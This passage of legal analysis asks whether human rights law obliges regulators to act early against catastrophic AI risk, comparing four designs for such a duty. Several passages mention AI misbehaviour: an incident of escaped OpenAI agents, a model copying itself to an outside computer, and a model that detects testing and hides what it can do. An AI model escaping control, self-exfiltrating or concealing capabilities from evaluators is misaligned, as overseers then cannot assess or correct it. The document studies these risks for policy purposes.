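In *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, the Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that this committee of independent experts monitors. Under this interpretation, states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies (paragraph 18). A state can violate the right even if nobody dies (paragraph 7). The measures must be reasonable and need not impose disproportionate burdens on the state (paragraph 21).

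This standard drops two of the hardest parts of the Osman test, since the threat need not be immediate or directed at anyone in particular. It keeps a version of the knowledge requirement, but the Committee does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or attach a probability to it.

Druzin and colleagues think the Osman test is too narrow for grave and uncertain dangers, and treat the general comment as evidence that human rights law has adopted precaution. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who compared intervening at the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. But the Human Rights Committee mentions the precautionary approach only in a paragraph about the environment, climate change and unsustainable development, where it asks states to pay "due regard" to the approach. A better precedent for AI comes three paragraphs later, where the Committee says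 that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the technology, but only for weapons.

The European judgments give mixed support to the arguments for another threshold. *Tătar* concerned the right to private life, not the right to life, and in *Öneryıldız* experts had already reported that the methane could explode.

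The argument would be stronger without its second and third steps. The duty to protect life already covers an AI catastrophe that is reasonably foreseeable, so precaution adds little there. If the catastrophe is not foreseeable, the argument depends entirely on precaution in the area where its legal status is weakest. A campaigner would do better to use the official warnings about AI to show that the threat is foreseeable.

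### Ten to fifteen years

The Committee has been cautious when applying its own standard. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, sought protection in New Zealand because the rising sea threatened his home, but New Zealand deported him in 2015. In *Teitiota v New Zealand*, published in January 2020, the Committee accepted that the sea was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable. But it rejected his claim because, according to the Climate Litigation Database, it reasoned that the remaining ten to fifteen years gave Kiribati enough time to protect its people. Two members dissented. One objected that "potable" water is not always safe to drink, and the other that the majority had placed an unreasonable burden of proof on Teitiota.

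*Teitiota* was about whether New Zealand could send a man into danger, not whether it had to control a danger at home. New Zealand could point to measures that another government might still take, but when a regulator says there is time for someone to intervene, intervening is its own job. The Committee blurred this distinction in *Billy v Australia* (2022), about low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, where it relied partly on the time that Australia itself had left to act. Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy* to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the islanders lost on the right to life and won on other rights. Australia was also already building sea walls, and a state that had done nothing would have a weaker case for relying on the time left.

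Enforcement is a larger problem. General comments do not bind states. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty. The lower threshold is therefore hardest to enforce against the countries where companies build most of the strongest models.

### Diligence by the states that host developers

In an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Due diligence requires states to make a proper effort, but not to succeed. The Court called the standard stringent and said that it includes a precautionary approach and depends on a state's means and the available science. It described the risks that states must prevent by considering the probability and severity of harm together.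 It also said that a state may break international law by failing to regulate private emitters or by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels.

This opinion is probably the most useful recent authority for anyone who wants a duty on regulators, because it connects a slow global danger to individual licences. It does not by itself extend to AI, because the judges were applying environmental law and had a scientific consensus on climate change that has no equivalent for AI. The opinion is also not binding, although other courts will take it seriously.

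Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, applied similar thinking to AI in an open letter published on 14 September 2026 and reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that the few states hosting leading developers have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. He asked those states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and oblige companies to examine their effects on human rights. He also urged the United States and China to align their rules so that neither gains from weaker ones.

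An open letter creates no legal duty, but paragraph 22 of the general comment gives Türk's view some support. In that paragraph, the Human Rights Committee says that states must control companies based in their territory if the companies' activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. Under the European Court's ruling in *Duarte Agostinho*, by contrast, a person in Portugal cannot usually complain about dangers that another state fails to control. The United States also rejects the Committee's broad reading. Putting the main duty on host states still makes practical sense, because only they can inspect a developer's laboratory or stop a training run.

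### Speculation and lost benefits

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no agreement that the danger exists, so regulation should wait until regulators know more.

Druzin and colleagues answer by quoting Robert van Lierop, who represented Vanuatu in the climate negotiations of 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Van Lierop was right to worry about the climate, but people have also predicted disasters that never came, so one correct warning doesn't show that the next is sound. A better answer is that regulators will not learn more just by waiting. If developers stop cooperating with Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, it will understand frontier AI no better in five years. McGinnis's objection is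 a reasonable one against an early ban, but it comes close to supporting a duty to investigate.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution can be a reason both for and against the same rule, because a rule against one danger usually creates or prolongs another. A regulator that delays an AI model may also delay the medicines that scientists would have found with it. Suppose those medicines would save 2,000 lives a year. In the earlier example, where AI brought a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a million deaths, a year's ban would prevent at most 1,000 expected deaths but cause 2,000 by delaying the medicines. Mandatory testing, which saved an expected 200 lives a year, would still be worthwhile if it delayed the medicines by a month, which would cause about 167 deaths.

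In *Hristozov*, the European Court of Human Rights gave states wide freedom to withhold unauthorised drugs, even from dying patients. A state is therefore much more likely to breach human rights law by failing to control a dangerous product than by delaying a useful one. This strengthens Sunstein's objection, since a nervous regulator would have a legal reason to ignore patients harmed by delay.

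Critics of AI regulation cite Sunstein, but according to Druzin and colleagues, he makes an exception for potentially catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and thinks a large margin of safety makes sense, provided that governments choose the least costly way to get it.

### Judges, parliaments and unlimited claims

A low threshold could let judges decide how fast a country develops its most important new industry. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, does not expect his colleagues to do this. In *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), he writes that the Court has no master plan for AI and will work case by case. None of its leading judgments on digital technology has concerned AI as such. Member states must act first, and cases will reach the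 Court only after national and European rules are in use.

Bårdsen expects the Court to build on its existing judgments about technology, interpret the Convention in light of present-day conditions, and consider any consensus that emerges in national and international law. He singles out rights including privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination. He does not list the right to life, although he stresses that his list is incomplete.

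His approach respects elected governments, but if no state has regulated a danger, and the Court waits for a consensus while each government waits for the others, no government has to act first. Judges also intrude much less when they make a government decide than when they decide for it. The objection about democracy is strongest where a parliament has debated a danger and chosen to accept it, and much weaker where ministers have missed a deadline to answer a parliamentary committee.

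Another objection is that the claims would never end. If a small chance of an enormous disaster is enough, campaigners could demand action on asteroids, volcanoes and every laboratory in the country. The judges in *Osman* feared placing impossible burdens on the police. One reply is to require a plausible mechanism, as the German judges did in the collider case. Another is to require only that the regulator answer each credible warning, since stopping every activity that drew one would be absurd. A regulator that received 500 credible warnings a year and spent three working days on each would need about seven staff, at 220 working days per person.

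### Attention to present harms

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to the whole discussion of future AI catastrophes, much of which comes from the heads of AI companies. They argue that it diverts attention from what AI is doing to people now. They also argue that it treats risk as a technical property of a model, so developers and their technical experts become responsible for managing it, and questions about rights and remedies are neglected.

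One of Domino and Weedon's examples is from June 2026, when Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American officials feared that someone could bypass the safeguards and use the models for hacking, and an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Domino and Weedon complain that it never gave a clear process or standard of evidence. They also note that the independent investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions that contributed to the incident.

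Their criticism is fair, but it is a stronger argument against leaving safety to developers than against a public duty to prevent catastrophes. A duty on regulators would move responsibility from companies to a body that people can challenge in court. The suspension of Fable 5 also suggests that governments will act on frightening possibilities whether or not the law requires it. Without a legal threshold, neither the company nor the public can check whether the fear was justified. However, the competition for money and staff is real, because an agency that spends its budget on preventing extinction will have less to help people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm.

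### Four designs

Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. There are at least four ways to design a duty that would apply earlier than the Osman test.

| Design | Trigger | Burden of proof | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls as severity rises | A probability of harm, which may be lower the worse the harm would be | The claimant shows a plausible mechanism; the regulator must then justify inaction | Guesswork about probabilities; imagined disasters that outweigh everything else |
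| Duty to assess and give reasons | A credible warning | The claimant produces the warning; the regulator shows that it studied and answered it | Careful reports followed by no action |
| Special duty of diligence | Concrete reasons to doubt a particular developer | The claimant shows what the regulator knew; the regulator explains why it did not step in | Blindness to dangers from developers that obey the rules |
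| Specific duty in a statute | An event that the legislature has defined | The claimant shows that the event happened | Missed dangers that nobody foresaw; companies that work around the definition |

The falling threshold comes from *Kalkar*, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose three months of additional tests would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, but would delay medical uses that would save 100 lives in that time. On average, the tests save more lives than the delay loses if the chance of the disaster is above 100 ÷ (½ × 1,000,000), or 1 in 5,000. For a disaster that kills ten million, the threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. For one that kills all eight billion people alive, it is 1 in 40 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so for the largest disasters the design depends almost entirely on whether judges find the mechanism plausible.

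The duty to assess and give reasons would be the easiest for courts to adopt. The European Court has already required studies in *Taşkın* and *Cannavacciuolo*, and judges can, without deciding who was right, check whether a regulator answered a warning. The duty would suit Bårdsen's cautious approach, and it would have made the American officials explain themselves over Fable 5. The duty's weakness is that a regulator can comply fully and still license something disastrous.

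The special duty of diligence from *Kotilainen* is narrower and requires a licence or some other condition that a developer can break. It may also discourage developers from reporting incidents if every report can lead to a suspension, so the regulator would have to punish concealment more severely than the incidents themselves.

A statute is the most precise of the four and best answers the objection about democracy, because the legislature itself chooses the trigger. For example, a statute could require the regulator to suspend testing if a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission. The judges in *Kalkar* distrusted fixed standards because scientific progress makes them outdated, and AI changes far faster than reactors did. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to review the list of triggers every year.

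### Ten advisers who disagree

Suppose Britain licenses frontier models and a developer applies to release a new one. The regulator asks ten independent experts how likely it is that someone will use the model within a year to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. Six say 1 in a million, three say 1 in 1,000, and one says 1 in 100. The additional tests would have the costs and benefits described above. The developer has obeyed every rule. A claim against the regulator under *Osman* would almost certainly fail as long as most experts dismiss the risk.

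With a falling threshold, the result depends on how the regulator combines the experts' estimates. If it uses the median, one in a million, it should grant the licence, because that is far below the threshold of 1 in 5,000. The average is about 1 in 770, far above the threshold, so using it would mean insisting on the tests. One alarmed expert accounts for most of that average, but even without her it is about 1 in 3,000, still high enough to require the tests. The average seems the better guide here, because a one-in-four or one-in-five chance that the worried experts are right would justify three months' delay. But a developer could reasonably complain that the regulator had let a minority decide.

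Under a duty to assess and give reasons, the regulator would have to find out why the experts disagree. Perhaps the four who are worried think the model detected that it was being tested and concealed what it could do. Engineers may be able to check that. If so, the regulator could hardly justify licensing the model before they had tried. If not, the regulator may side with the majority as long as it explains why. A judge would quash a decision that ignored the minority, but would let a well-reasoned decision stand even if it was wrong.

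The special duty of diligence would not arise, because nobody has a reason to suspect this developer. That would change if an employee told the regulator that the developer had left its worst test results out of the application. The regulator would then have to withhold or suspend the licence until it had seen those results, even if all ten experts had been reassuring.

A regulator's statutory duty depends on what the legislature wrote. If the law requires a refusal only when a model fails a listed test, the regulator has no specific duty to refuse this one, and the experts' disagreement is irrelevant. But Parliament could also legislate for disagreement, for example by requiring additional tests whenever at least three of ten independent experts put the chance of mass deaths above 1 in 10,000. Four do so here, so the regulator would have to order the tests. Such a rule is crude, and a government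 could defeat it by appointing complacent experts, so the law would also have to say who chooses them.
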